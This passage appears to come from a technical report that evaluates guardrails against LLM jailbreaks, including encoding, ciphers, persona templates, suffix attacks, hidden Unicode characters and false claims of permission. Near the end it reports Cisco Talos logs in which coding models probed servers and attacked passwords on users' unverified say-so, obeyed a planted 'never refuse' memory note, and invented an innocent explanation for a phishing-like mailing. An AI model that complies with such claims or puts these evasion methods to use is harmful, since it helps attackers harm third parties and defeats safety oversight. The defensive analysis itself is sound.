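| WildJailbreak (varied jailbreaks) | 44 | 49 | 54 | 88 |
| AIM (a persona template) | 100 | 55 | 49 | 100 |
| Developer mode (another template) | 100 | 40 | 65 | 100 |
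| Base64 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 98 |
| Combined techniques | 0 | 0 | 97 | 99 |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 51 | 73 | 100 |
| GPTFuzz (mutated templates) | 100 | 64 | 81 | 100 |
| GCG | 60 | 46 | 76 | 81 |
| TAP | 33 | 39 | 56 | 83 |
| PAIR (a model rewrites the prompt after each attempt) | 33 | 49 | 62 | 77 |

Prompt Guard again caught every template and missed most of the reworded requests. It also missed all the Base64 prompts, which Llama Guard 4 caught. Some results differ a lot from the earlier test by Wang and colleagues, in which Prompt Guard let through 42% of the AutoDAN prompts; here it caught them all. Evidently, prompts from the same named attack can look different from one test to another.

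Another experiment by Chang and colleagues helps explain why templates are easy to catch. They started with an empty library and added a prompt whenever the answer check caught an attack that the prompt check had missed. After a few examples, the system detected nearly all the AIM, developer mode, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz attacks, but it was much worse at detecting TAP and PAIR. The researchers found that AutoDAN prompts gave essentially the same role-play instruction in different words, while TAP and PAIR prompts varied more in meaning.

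Checking the answer with the same guardrail caught few of the attacks that the input check had missed. Among attacks that drew harmful answers from ChatGLM3-6B, Llama Guard 4 missed 41% when checking the prompt and caught only 14% of those when checking the answer. AutoDefense, which uses several language-model agents to judge answers and doesn't check prompts, caught 47% of all the harmful answers.

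Llama Guard 4's perfect score on Base64 doesn't mean that guard models can deal with encoding in general. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guardrail models on attacks against reasoning models and found that encrypted instructions reduced their accuracy more than any other attack strategy. PolyGuard-8B, which *TRACE* counts among the state-of-the-art models, had an F1-score of only 30% on final answers. (F1 combines the share of harmful items a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct.)

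Guard models still seem to be a better starting point than lighter safeguards. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), an attack written in fluent prose succeeded 74% of the time without a safeguard and 3% with an 8-billion-parameter guard model. With five of the other six safeguards, the rate stayed within the margin of error of the undefended estimate. In *HE-Guardrail*, Llama Guard cut GCG's success rate from 13% to 2%, a much larger drop than Wang and colleagues measured. It had almost no effect on ActorAttack (16.3% to 16.2%).

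Newer protected models would also change the top row of the first table. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* compared plain harmful requests with jailbroken versions of them on eight open-weight models. The average rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the jailbroken ones. An attack success rate therefore includes some requests that would have worked without a jailbreak, so a test needs plain requests as a second baseline.

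Three of the larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. They may have learned to refuse anything that resembles a jailbreak, although the benchmark paper also lists misunderstood prompts and scoring errors as possible explanations. If they have, a guardrail that mainly detects jailbreak templates would add little protection. It could still help smaller models, whose unsafe rate rose by about 21 percentage points under attack. Role-play templates and requests wrapped in a fixed format were the most successful categories across the eight models.

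Translating a harmful request now rarely works as a jailbreak on its own. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) tested single harmful requests in four low-resource languages, and only a DeepSeek model gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time (17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili). Because so few of these attacks succeed, a test would need many prompts to show whether a guardrail helps.

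### False positives and delay

Wang and colleagues measured false positives on 805 ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval and 1,000 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. GradientCuff had the highest false positive rate on AlpacaEval (8.3%), and SelfDefend's direct version had the highest on OR-Bench (22.1%).

Their overall comparison gives the OR-Bench results on a scale from the best guardrail to the worst. The perplexity filter did best, and if we assume that it flagged nothing, we can convert the scale back into approximate false positive rates. If it flagged a few prompts, the estimates below are slightly too low. The table covers the eight configurations that clearly lowered the average attack success rate from 23.7%, the rate without guardrails.

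| Guardrail | Average attack success | Estimated false positives on OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner (prompts) | 13.5% | 10% |
| GuardReasoner (answers) | 14.1% | 2% |
| WildGuard (prompts) | 14.3% | 12% |
| GradientCuff | 14.8% | 10% |
| SelfDefend (intent) | 15.0% | 9% |
| WildGuard (answers) | 15.8% | 2% |
| SelfDefend (direct) | 16.0% | 22% |
| Prompt Guard | 16.3% | 2% |

Using GuardReasoner or WildGuard to check answers instead of prompts made little difference to attack success but removed most of the false positives. This makes sense because a question about how to kill a computer process may sound alarming even though the answer is obviously harmless. However, the guardrails ran at their own thresholds, so stricter settings on the answers might have prevented more attacks but also caused more false positives.

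These rates would be lower on ordinary traffic, because OR-Bench deliberately includes difficult cases. Chang and colleagues tested guardrails on 1,000 harmless prompts written mostly by ChatGPT, 100 of them role-play. Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1%, Prompt Guard 0.6%, their own system 1.6% and OpenAI Moderation 2.2%.

Most of the guardrails that Wang and colleagues tested added no more than half a second to the response time. GuardReasoner and GradientCuff added the most. Some input guardrails reduced the average response time, probably because the model didn't have to answer the prompts they blocked. The newer GuardrailAgent takes an average of 6.8 seconds to check a prompt and another 3.6 seconds to check an answer, a delay that would be hard to accept in a chat service.

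Wang and colleagues also combined attack success, pass rate, delay, memory use and false positives into one score with equal weights. Prompt Guard ranked first, though it had no measurable effect on six of the nine attacks. GuardReasoner, when run on prompts, ranked last despite having the lowest attack success rate. For a defender choosing a guardrail against a particular attack, that attack's column is more useful than the combined score.

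### A study of six attack categories

Onitiju and Vakilinia (2026) tested a different kind of guardrail in *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models*. They collected jailbreaks from Reddit, Discord, GitHub and other sites between April and August 2025, then wrote variations until they had 10,000 prompts. They gave 2,000 to each of five models. The share that succeeded ranged from 11.9% for Llama 2 70B to 29.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

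Their guardrail checks only the prompt. It combines lists of suspicious patterns, a comparison with known attacks and a classifier for toxic language, and it adds about 15 milliseconds. Detection varied by category:

| Category | Detected | False positives | What the guardrail looks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role impersonation | 94% | 3% | Similarity to known jailbreak personas, plus openly unethical requests |
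| Privilege escalation | 91% | 4% | Phrases that try to override instructions |
| Obfuscation | 85% | 7% | Base64-like strings, combining accents and words in capitals |
| Logic subversion | 82% | 5% | Hypothetical wording, justifications and several speakers |
| Data exfiltration | 79% | 5% | The paper lists no weights or threshold |
| Social engineering | 68% | 6% | Urgent or pressuring phrases |

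The published formulas show what these rates measure. The guardrail flags role impersonation when

0.7 × (similarity to a known persona) + 0.3 × (number of unethical phrases) ≥ 0.65

A prompt with no listed phrase therefore needs a similarity of about 0.93 to be flagged, so it must be nearly a copy of a known persona. One listed phrase lowers the requirement to 0.5. Since the researchers produced many of the test prompts by varying known jailbreaks, the 94% detection rate is weak evidence of how well the method detects new personas. Social engineering probably scored lowest because people can apply pressure without using the expected phrases.

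The obfuscation rule is too broad as published. Its score is the number of tricks found divided by three, and the threshold is 0.30, so one trick is enough to trigger the rule. Any word of three or more capital letters counts as a trick, including "NASA" and "HTML". This seems inconsistent with the reported false positive rates of 3% for technical documentation and 2% for code, so the version tested may differ from the published one.

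The breakdown of successful attacks by model is weaker evidence still. Every privilege escalation attack apparently succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo and none succeeded against Llama 2, but the figures for all five models are multiples of 25%, which suggests about four prompts per model. The social engineering figures are similarly multiples of one sixth. Onitiju and Vakilinia advise against using GPT-3.5 Turbo where privileges matter, which is a strong recommendation to base on so few prompts.

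The test of 400 harmless prompts is more useful because it separates kinds of legitimate use. The guardrail flagged 12% of the role-playing games, 9% of the hypothetical discussions and 7% of the creative writing. The role-playing figure comes from only 50 prompts, and the hypothetical figure can't be exact, because no whole number out of 40 prompts gives 9%. Still, it is plausible that a guardrail that flags personas and hypothetical wording would mostly inconvenience people who write fiction.

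## Which layer should catch disguised text?

Classifiers vary a lot in how well they interpret disguised text. In the tests by Chang and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 caught every Base64 prompt, while Prompt Guard caught none. Preprocessing can close much of that gap when the disguise leaves something odd in the input, such as an encoding, look-alike characters or a machine-generated suffix. When it doesn't, the best evidence is the model's answer, read together with the prompt.

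### Unicode normalisation

Computers store each character as a number assigned by the Unicode standard. Some characters look identical but have different numbers, such as the Latin and Cyrillic versions of "a". *Data interference* (2025), a paper on errors in text collections, calls these homoglyphs. Zero-width characters are invisible. A word containing either looks normal to a person, but a classifier receives different numbers and may not recognise it.

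Unicode normalisation replaces such variants with a standard form. For example, Unicode's procedures convert full-width letters to ordinary ones, but they leave the Cyrillic "a" alone because it is a separate letter. A defender therefore also needs a table of look-alike characters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector for AI-written text, applies its table first, then simplifies quotation marks and dashes, removes accents and invisible formatting characters, and collapses repeated spaces. This cleaning works best when applied only to live traffic, because cleaning the training data too removes the disguised examples that the detector would have learned from.

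Some of the clearest measurements also come from AI-text detectors, which face the same disguises. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, inserted zero-width characters into documents and then cleaned the text. Cleaning restored 97% of the documents exactly, and all nine detectors regained their original performance. When look-alike characters were replaced using a table of 47 pairs, detection recovered to between 86% and 104% of its original rate. Unicode's much longer list removed more of the substituted characters (98.0% compared with 61.8%), but detection did not recover, and four detectors wrongly flagged more human writing. The longer list probably also rewrites characters that belong in the text.

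*Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier and code that also reverses odd spellings, such as digits used as letters or spaces inserted within words. Six disguises lowered the classifier's F1-score by about 9 percentage points, and cleaning the text recovered 6.9 of those points. The developers wrote both the disguises and the code that undoes them, so unfamiliar spellings would probably lower the score more. The code skips web addresses, email addresses and numbers, because turning digits into letters would garble a phone number or an order code.

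Normalisation can damage other harmless text. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) points out that Indic scripts and some emoji need zero-width characters, so a filter should target only the patterns that people use to hide messages. Removing accents changes the meaning of words in languages such as Vietnamese, and a look-alike table can turn a Russian sentence into a mixture of two alphabets. One way to avoid this is to give the classifier the cleaned copy and the protected model the original.

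Under that arrangement, though, an attacker can write a whole message in invisible characters, and if cleaning deletes it from the classifier's copy, only the model receives it. *Reverse CAPTCHA* reports that models almost never follow such messages without tools or a hint, but can decode the characters with tools. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends inspecting both versions, logging what cleaning removed and raising an alert when hidden characters disappear. The model's copy should also omit characters that serve only to hide a message.

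### Bounded decoding

A decoder looks for text in a known encoding and turns it back into plain language. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) put a decoder in front of Llama Guard 3. The decoder first tries to read the prompt as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the prompt is in Zulu and, if so, translates it. Otherwise it tries every shift of a Caesar cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, until a language detector recognises English.

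| Disguise | Caught by Llama Guard alone | Caught by DecipherGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Base64 | 2.55% | 98.74% |
| Caesar cipher | 4.84% | 84.91% |
| Zulu | 32.73% | 76.33% |

Decoding can explain only part of the improvement, because a decoded Base64 prompt is just the plain request, and Llama Guard caught only 81.64% of the plain requests. The remaining gain must come from DecipherGuard's other component, fine-tuning Llama Guard on 940 jailbreak prompts. Across all ten attacks in the study, the decoder alone raised detection from 57.65% to 76.23%, while fine-tuning alone raised it to 92.31%.

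Fine-tuning's apparent advantage may be overstated, because the training prompts included every kind of attack in the test. The classifier may just have learned to flag Base64 as dangerous. Testing it on the 2,000 harmless prompts probably wouldn't reveal this, because they came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions.

A better test would include harmless encoded text. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) pairs each disguise with a harmless request of the same form, such as decoding a Base64 greeting or asking why spaces appear as "%20" in web addresses. When the system in *Reflex-Guard* (2026) decodes part of a prompt, it labels that part as decoded. Many ordinary words are also valid Base64, so a decoder should keep only readable output.

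Decoding needs a limit because an attacker can encode a message several times, and some compressed formats expand enormously when unpacked. A sensible decoder stops after a few passes or at a maximum length and escalates anything that still looks encoded. Yang and colleagues' published procedure stops after one successful decoding, so a second layer of encoding would remain. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), which concerns payments by AI agents, lists Base64 and URL encoding as gaps in its scanner that a decoding pass would fix, but it does not test nested encodings.

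Normalisation should come before decoding, since one invisible character can break a Base64 string, and spelling repair should come after, since it would corrupt a string that is still encoded. Decoding adds little delay. DecipherGuard's decoder added 37.7 milliseconds to a check that took 333 milliseconds, and almost all of the added time was for the Caesar cipher.

### Language identification and translation

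Translating a request into English helps a classifier that learned mostly from English examples. DecipherGuard caught 76.33% of requests in Zulu, close to the 81.64% that Llama Guard caught in plain English, so translation removed most of the disadvantage. However, DecipherGuard translates only Zulu, and a general version would need to cover every language that the protected model can follow. The reported delay of half a millisecond is also misleading because it is a median over all prompts, most of which needed no translation.

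Language identification is least reliable on short messages, names and mixed languages. Someone who asks for help with their code in a mixture of Spanish and English isn't disguising anything, and a bad translation could make an innocent phrase look alarming. Language-specific rules have similar problems. In a test of 50 harmless samples, the payment scanner's false alarms came from Hebrew policy text, code blocks and numbered tutorial steps, with two cases each.

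Another option is to train the classifier on the languages directly. The original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, included translated examples in the training data. Translation alone rarely works as a jailbreak on current models, as the earlier tests showed, so either method mainly helps when an attacker combines translation with another technique.

### Perplexity filtering

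Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is according to a language model. For a text of *t* tokens (words or parts of words), the formula is:

PPL = exp(−(1/*t*) × Σ ln *p*(token | all earlier tokens))

If the model gives every token in a text a probability of 1/16, the text's perplexity is 16. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024) measured an average perplexity of 15.93 for ordinary documents and 290.64 for machine-made documents designed to stop a retrieval system from answering.

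Suppose a request has 20 tokens with a probability of 1/16 each, followed by a 20-token suffix with a probability of 1/4,096 each. The average of −ln *p* is (2.77 + 8.32)/2 = 5.55, which gives a perplexity of 256. Yang and colleagues flagged anything above 106, so their filter would catch this prompt. If the request has 80 ordinary tokens instead, the average falls to 0.8 × 2.77 + 0.2 × 8.32 = 3.88 and the perplexity to about 48, so the filter would miss the same suffix. A windowed filter solves this by measuring perplexity over a few tokens at a time. Any window entirely within the suffix has a perplexity of 4,096, however long the request is.

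Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested both versions of the filter on GCG suffixes. Almost none got past either version, but the whole-prompt filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary prompts and the windowed one 8.9%. The filter that Wang and colleagues tested missed most GCG prompts, presumably because its threshold was looser. Jain and colleagues then changed the attack to also optimise for low perplexity. Nearly all the new prompts passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one.

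Perplexity filtering misses readable jailbreaks and also flags some harmless material. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that code, web addresses and mathematics have naturally high perplexity, so no single threshold suits every topic. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), fluent planted documents even had a lower average perplexity (11.4) than genuine financial ones (20.1), so a filter there would discard the wrong documents. Jain and colleagues suggest passing high-perplexity prompts to other defences instead of rejecting them, which suits a filter with this many false positives much better.

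### Perturb-and-vote

SmoothLLM randomly alters several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each copy and returns an answer that agrees with the majority. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of red-teaming, explains that these random changes work because machine-made suffixes are fragile.

If a suffix still works in 20% of the altered copies, a majority vote over five copies cuts its success rate to 5.8%, assuming the copies are independent. But if a disguise survives in 80% of copies, the vote raises its success rate to 94.2%. The method therefore does little against attacks other than fragile suffixes.

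When Yin and colleagues tested SmoothLLM, average attack success fell from 23.7% to 0.4%, but the system refused 96.4% of harmless requests and added about thirteen times the model's normal response time. The refusal figure may not be typical. Yin and colleagues measured a 95.0% refusal rate on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, while Wang and colleagues found no guardrail that refused more than 8.3% of them, so the two implementations must have behaved very differently. The extra compute is harder to avoid, because the model has to process every copy of the prompt.

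Random changes also damage text that depends on exact characters, such as code, names and passwords. They may do more harm in languages the model handles less well. Jain and colleagues had another model paraphrase the prompt instead, which avoids introducing typing errors but loses the exact wording. Both methods change the request the model answers, so they are best used only on prompts that another check has already flagged.

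### Where preprocessing stops

These steps work only when the text contains something unusual. When Shill and Nandi replaced about a fifth of the words in each document with synonyms, cleaning restored none of the documents. The same limit applies when a jailbreaker uses harmless words as a code, because each word is spelled correctly and could belong in an innocent request.

Requests split into fragments are an intermediate case, because each fragment may be ordinary but the way they fit together can be detectable. Yin and colleagues' defence, which rebuilds the request from a summary, cut the success rate of attacks hidden in ciphers and code structures from 15.2% to 0.1%, while wrongly refusing about 2% of harmless requests. However, the defence needs several calls to a large model and still examines only the prompt.

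The protected model often undoes the disguise itself. In a reconstruction attack, it assembles the fragments as it begins its answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that these attacks often become detectable at that point, because the reassembled text resembles the ciphers that input classifiers learn to block. In an output-obfuscation attack, the user asks the model to disguise its answer. Some disguised answers, such as those in Base64, are recognisable on their own, but others, such as those in the food-flavouring code mentioned earlier, make sense only when read with the prompt.

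The original Constitutional Classifiers already dealt with part of this problem. Sharma and colleagues wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content, and had a model generate training examples from it. The output classifier scored each answer token by token, so the system could stop an answer midway. They also trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a coded way of communicating.

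Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by classifiers, offering up to $15,000 for a method that worked on all ten test questions about weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten that were even half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version refused far fewer, and it blocked over 95% of the jailbreaks in an automated test, compared with 14% without classifiers.

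### How much the exchange classifier helps

Further testing of this design produced the reconstruction and output-obfuscation attacks, which led Cunningham and colleagues to compare it with an exchange classifier. They called an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Red-teamers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries against the separate classifiers and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, as did one of the 2.

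The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute because it ran a larger model on the answers than the old output classifier did. Part of any improvement could therefore come from the model's size rather than its access to the prompt.

Counts of 13 and 2 are also small enough for luck to matter. We can check this by treating the discoveries as a Poisson process, in which rare events happen independently at a constant rate. The exchange classifier received 24.5% of the combined queries. If both systems were equally strong, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a 24.5% chance of being one of its own, so:

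P(2 or fewer out of 15) = 0.015 + 0.071 + 0.163 = 0.249

Chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about one time in four. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the exchange classifier's rate to the older system's runs from about 0.05 to 2.1, so the data are compatible with anything from a twentyfold improvement to a system twice as easy to break.

Adding later results makes the case somewhat stronger. Cunningham and colleagues built two more systems around exchange classifiers, one of which also used a probe. Red-teamers found 5 vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to one system and 1 in 198,000 queries to the other. The three systems together had 8 in 993,000, and the same calculation gives a probability of 4.5%. But the researchers had also updated the classifiers, replaced half the questions and changed the rewards. The queries aren't independent either, since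 one person may send thousands while developing a single attack, so the calculation understates the uncertainty. The better argument for exchange classifiers is still that they receive evidence the other classifiers lack.

### Whether disguise spoils the answer

Disguising a request can make the model less useful to the attacker, as when Claude Opus 4's GPQA Diamond score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% or 49%, but this protection is weaker on newer models. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which used ciphers, on five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking setting, lost only 7.7%. The stronger models could decode ciphers that Haiku could not. Accuracy still fell more on questions that required more reasoning, and an early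 test on a longer agentic task found a 40% loss even for a version of Opus 4.6. But defenders shouldn't rely on disguises to make answers less accurate, and as models improve, a decoder that handles only standard encodings will miss more of the disguises they can read.

Most of these disguises still failed against Anthropic's exchange classifier for biology, which Zhu and colleagues tested with 25 harmful prompts. Some complex ciphers evaded it between 52% and 92% of the time, but they reduced the model's accuracy by about a third. A prefix optimised against the classifier evaded it at least 92% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%, so even the exchange classifier needs a backup.

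### Primary and backup layers for each disguise

These results support the following assignments:

| Disguise | Primary layer | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike or invisible characters, odd spelling | Normalisation, with the input classifier checking both versions | Exchange classifier |
| Standard encodings and simple ciphers | Bounded decoder feeding the input classifier | Exchange classifier |
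| Machine-made suffixes | Windowed perplexity filter that escalates to the input classifier | Output classifier |
| Less-used languages | Translation for the input classifier | Exchange classifier |
| Requests split into fragments | Exchange classifier | Rebuild-and-compare check on the prompt |
| Ordinary words used as a code, or an invented cipher | Exchange classifier | Input classifier trained to block attempts to set up a code |

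The output classifier is the backup for suffixes because a suffix disguises the prompt but usually leaves the answer in plain language. Sharma and colleagues list GCG, a suffix attack, among the attacks that their output classifier helps to stop. Assigning coded text to the input classifier is probably the weakest choice, since that classifier can miss a code that the user introduces as a game or riddle.

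An attacker can also ask for the answer in Base64 or Zulu. Output classifiers therefore need the same decoder and translator as the input classifier, and these tools must work on partial text if the system is to stop an answer midway.

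## Which layer should catch role-play, fiction and false claims of permission?

Preprocessing has nothing to correct in a prompt that asks the model to play a chemist with no rules, or in one that claims the user owns the server they want to break into, because both make the request in plain words. Only the frame (the story, role or claim around the request) is false.

Fiction and claims of permission still need different layers. Working instructions for a nerve agent are dangerous even when a fictional character recites them, so a classifier can detect the harm in the answer. But a penetration tester (someone paid to attack a system to find its weaknesses) and a criminal can send the same prompt and need the same answer, and neither the prompt nor the answer shows whether the sender really has permission.

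### Judging the goal without its frame

An intent-based classifier restates what the user wants without the frame, then judges the restated goal. For example, one prompt in *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) makes the model a consultant on a film whose main character manipulates online exams. Without the film, the user is asking for ways to cheat in an online exam, and that request is easier to judge.

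*SAID* (2025) uses the protected model itself to restate the prompt as its core intents. The system puts a preselected safety prefix before each intent and refuses the whole prompt if the model's response to any of them indicates danger. The researchers chose this rule because they consider a missed attack worse than a cautious refusal. However, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of intents. If each harmless intent has an independent 1% chance of raising one, a prompt with five such intents has a 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9% chance of being refused.

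The filter in *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) reads the whole conversation and takes several votes on the user's intent. If neither verdict leads by at least two votes, the filter evaluates the request again along with the competing reasons. Its instructions include a warning that harmless requests can also contain typical jailbreak patterns. *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs* (2025) trains the protected model to identify the intent before it answers. *Hiding in Plain Text* looks for the difference between a request's goal and its framing in the model's activations.

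Comparing the "direct" and "intent" versions of SelfDefend is a fairly clean test of whether restating the goal helps. Wang and colleagues found that the intent version did better than the direct one against mutated templates but not against hand-written jailbreaks. Yin and colleagues tested both versions on 390 DAN prompts, which tell the model to play a persona without rules. These prompts succeeded 42.8% of the time with no defence, 39.2% with the direct version and 37.4% with the intent version, so restating the goal made little difference here either.

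One likely reason is that the model restating the goal also reads the frame. Yin and colleagues argue that such defences depend on the same interpretive process that the attack manipulates. A model that accepts the story may restate the goal as "write a scene for a thriller" and judge it harmless.

The opposite error is to discard a frame that was true. If a classifier mistakenly restates a novelist's request for a poisoning scene as a request for how to poison someone, it will refuse it. It would be better to restate what the user would receive, which could be a scene in which a character falls ill, or a dose and a method surrounded by dialogue. A good test keeps the frame and changes the goal, as the benchmark in *Hiding in Plain Text* does. A classifier that still flags a film consultant's request when the script is about a harmless subject is reacting to the frame rather than the goal.

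### How DoubtProbe combines two checks

DoubtProbe (Yin et al., June 2026) runs a structural check and a semantic audit side by side to try to reduce this dependence on interpreting the user's intent.

The structural check has three steps, each carried out by a language model:

1. The Structurer breaks the prompt into labelled blocks of content, without judging whether any of it is safe.
2. The Reconstructor writes the request again from those blocks alone.
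3. The Comparator looks at the original, the blocks and the reconstruction, and reports whether anything important has gone missing or become vague.

The Structurer is allowed to be fooled. If a prompt hides a forbidden question in a piece of code, the blocks may describe only a program that joins some strings. The reconstruction will then lack the question, and the Comparator can detect the loss. The semantic audit meanwhile judges the original prompt directly. DoubtProbe blocks the request if either check objects:

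block = (structural check objects) OR (semantic audit objects)

The structural check has little to detect in role-play. A prompt that describes a lawless character and asks that character for instructions can pass through the process unchanged, because none of it is hidden. The table gives attack success rates in percent on Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model. PAIR prompts are fluent rewrites by another model, and CodeAttack hides requests in ciphers and code. The last column averages the refusal rates on two sets of harmless requests.

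| Defence | DAN | PAIR | CodeAttack | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 45.1 | 15.2 | 0.1 |
| Structural check only | 42.3 | 34.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Semantic audit only | 32.6 | 4.9 | 8.7 | 1.3 |
| Both (DoubtProbe) | 24.9 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The structural check nearly eliminated the code attacks but had almost no effect on DAN. The semantic audit did better on DAN, though about a third of the prompts still succeeded.

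The DAN result for the full system is hard to reconcile with the rows above it. The structural check alone lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points and the semantic audit alone by 10.2. If each check gave the same results when the two ran together, blocking whenever either flagged a problem could lower the rate by at most 10.7 points, to 32.1%. The reported rate is 24.9%, or about 28 fewer successful prompts, so the checks, the model's answers or the judge's verdicts must have varied between runs. The full system had a similar rate with Llama-3.1-70B, 24.4%, so the single-check results may be the unreliable ones. In either case, between a quarter and a third of these role-play prompts got through.

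Some role-play is easier to stop. Another 100 hand-written jailbreaks in the study never succeeded against the undefended Qwen model. They differed from the DAN set in both questions and templates, so it isn't clear which made the DAN set harder to stop.

Yin and colleagues also tested DoubtProbe against three attack programs that could adapt to it, using 100 harmful goals. LLM-Fuzzer succeeded on 4% of the goals, PAIR on 10% and AutoDAN on 22%. AutoDAN's prompts are mostly role-play, so its success fits DoubtProbe's weakness against DAN prompts.

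The full system added about 5% to the response time because it runs while the protected model is writing. It holds back the answer until both checks finish. The estimate comes from only ten prompts, each timed three times. DoubtProbe refused 6.8% of ordinary instructions with Llama-3.1-70B as the underlying model, compared with 2.2% with Qwen, so a defender would need to measure false positives again after changing models.

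### Why checking the answer works for fiction

Every defence described so far, except the trained model, checks the prompt. For fiction and personas, a classifier can get different evidence from the answer by testing whether the text would work as instructions without the character's name and the quotation marks.

In the guardrail tests by Wang and colleagues, WildGuard and GuardReasoner stopped most mutated role-play templates when they checked the model's answers. Checking prompts instead stopped nearly all of them but produced many more false positives. An input classifier is therefore a reasonable primary layer for familiar personas, and checking the answer is a strong backup for framings the classifier doesn't recognise.

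An output classifier may have an advantage over an exchange classifier here because it never receives the story in the prompt, so the story can't mislead it. The exchange classifier needs the prompt to interpret code words, but the prompt also exposes it to false excuses. Developers could reduce this risk by training the exchange classifier on harmful answers inside convincing fiction. They would need to test how much either effect matters.

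Checking the model's answer instead of the prompt should also block fewer harmless requests from novelists. A guardrail that looks for personas in prompts, like the one Onitiju and Vakilinia tested, will flag some harmless role-playing games, but most such games never produce anything that resembles working instructions.

### Why no classifier can verify permission

None of this helps with a false claim of permission. Suppose two people write, "This is my company's server. Please test whether this exploit works on it," but only one is telling the truth. Every classifier receives the same prompt and the same answer in both cases, so it has to flag both at the same rate.

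Asking the user for proof inside the chat doesn't solve the problem. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes conversations in which a user claims to be the model's developer and the model correctly replies that it can't check. The user then asks it to devise a test. The model writes the questions, decides what counts as a good answer, grades the replies and declares the user "Verified". In one case the model still refused to hand over API keys and internal addresses afterwards, so a false verdict doesn't always lead to a harmful answer. The verdict becomes dangerous when another part of the system relies on it.

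### What attackers' own logs contain

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, published evidence that attackers rely heavily on false claims of permission. Its researchers collected prompt logs and other files from attackers' machines that ran AI coding tools, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Most of the time, the attacker simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding.

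Claiming to own the target was one of the most common methods. In one set of 64 sessions, a Portuguese-speaking user wrote that a site or server was their own, and the model then probed it and attacked its passwords. The user had acknowledged that one address was shared hosting that didn't belong to the target, but password attacks on it followed.

Other users described their work as a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people to report flaws) or a capture-the-flag contest, in which players break into systems built to be attacked. A Chinese-speaking user repeatedly mentioned such a contest, but their targets included live surveillance-camera services.

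In a bulk-mail operation, the model first called the plan close to phishing because the recipients had never signed up. The operator replied that they were users of his old website. The model then withdrew its objection and invented an innocent explanation for why the address lists carried other companies' names, although the operator had elsewhere described those lists as separate third-party audiences.

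Some attackers made their false claims of permission persist across sessions. One fraudster wrote in the model's memory that all targets were "pre-approved" and that it should not refuse or question his intentions, so every later session began with that note. An input classifier could catch the note, since an instruction never to refuse is suspicious in itself, but only if it checks the memory as well as the latest message. Attackers also split work across sessions, files and agents, which only monitoring of activity across all of them can detect.

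The models sometimes objected. One asked for a bug bounty link or a written scope before testing a company's systems, and another refused to run an exploit on a live website without written authorisation. But repeating the words "bug bounty" was sometimes enough to change a refusal. When one user was building a tool to flood websites with traffic, the model objected only after it had supplied the basic version.

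An honest researcher's files could look much the same. Talos describes a workspace for a real private bug bounty, with an instruction file that listed the permitted and excluded hosts and the payment for each kind of flaw. A dishonest user could write an equally tidy file.

These logs aren't a representative sample. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the researchers found them because attackers had accidentally exposed them online. Careful attackers are probably under-represented, and they may be the ones who use ciphers. Talos also couldn't always tell who had permission, so some of the apparent jailbreaks may have been legitimate work. The study is good evidence that simple claims have worked on real systems, but Talos doesn't say how many users or conversations it examined, so a success rate can't be calculated from its "most".

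Google Cloud reports a similar tactic against Gemini. The group UNC2814 told the model to act as a senior security auditor while researching flaws in devices such as TP-Link routers. The pattern is therefore less likely to be limited to the logs Talos happened to find.

### Moving permission out of the prompt

A safeguard can distinguish the honest tester from the attacker if it receives a record of what the account is permitted to do along with the text. In the earlier notation, *v*(*x*) has to include this record. The record must come from a process that the user can't alter through the chat, so a memory file doesn't qualify.

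Anthropic now runs such a system for security work. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (6 October 2026) explains that the company's public models block most cyber work, while approved users get classifiers that block less. Applicants describe their work and provide details for an identity check. After approval, an organisation assigns its grant to particular workspaces, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. Because the permission is an account setting, nothing written in a prompt can create it.

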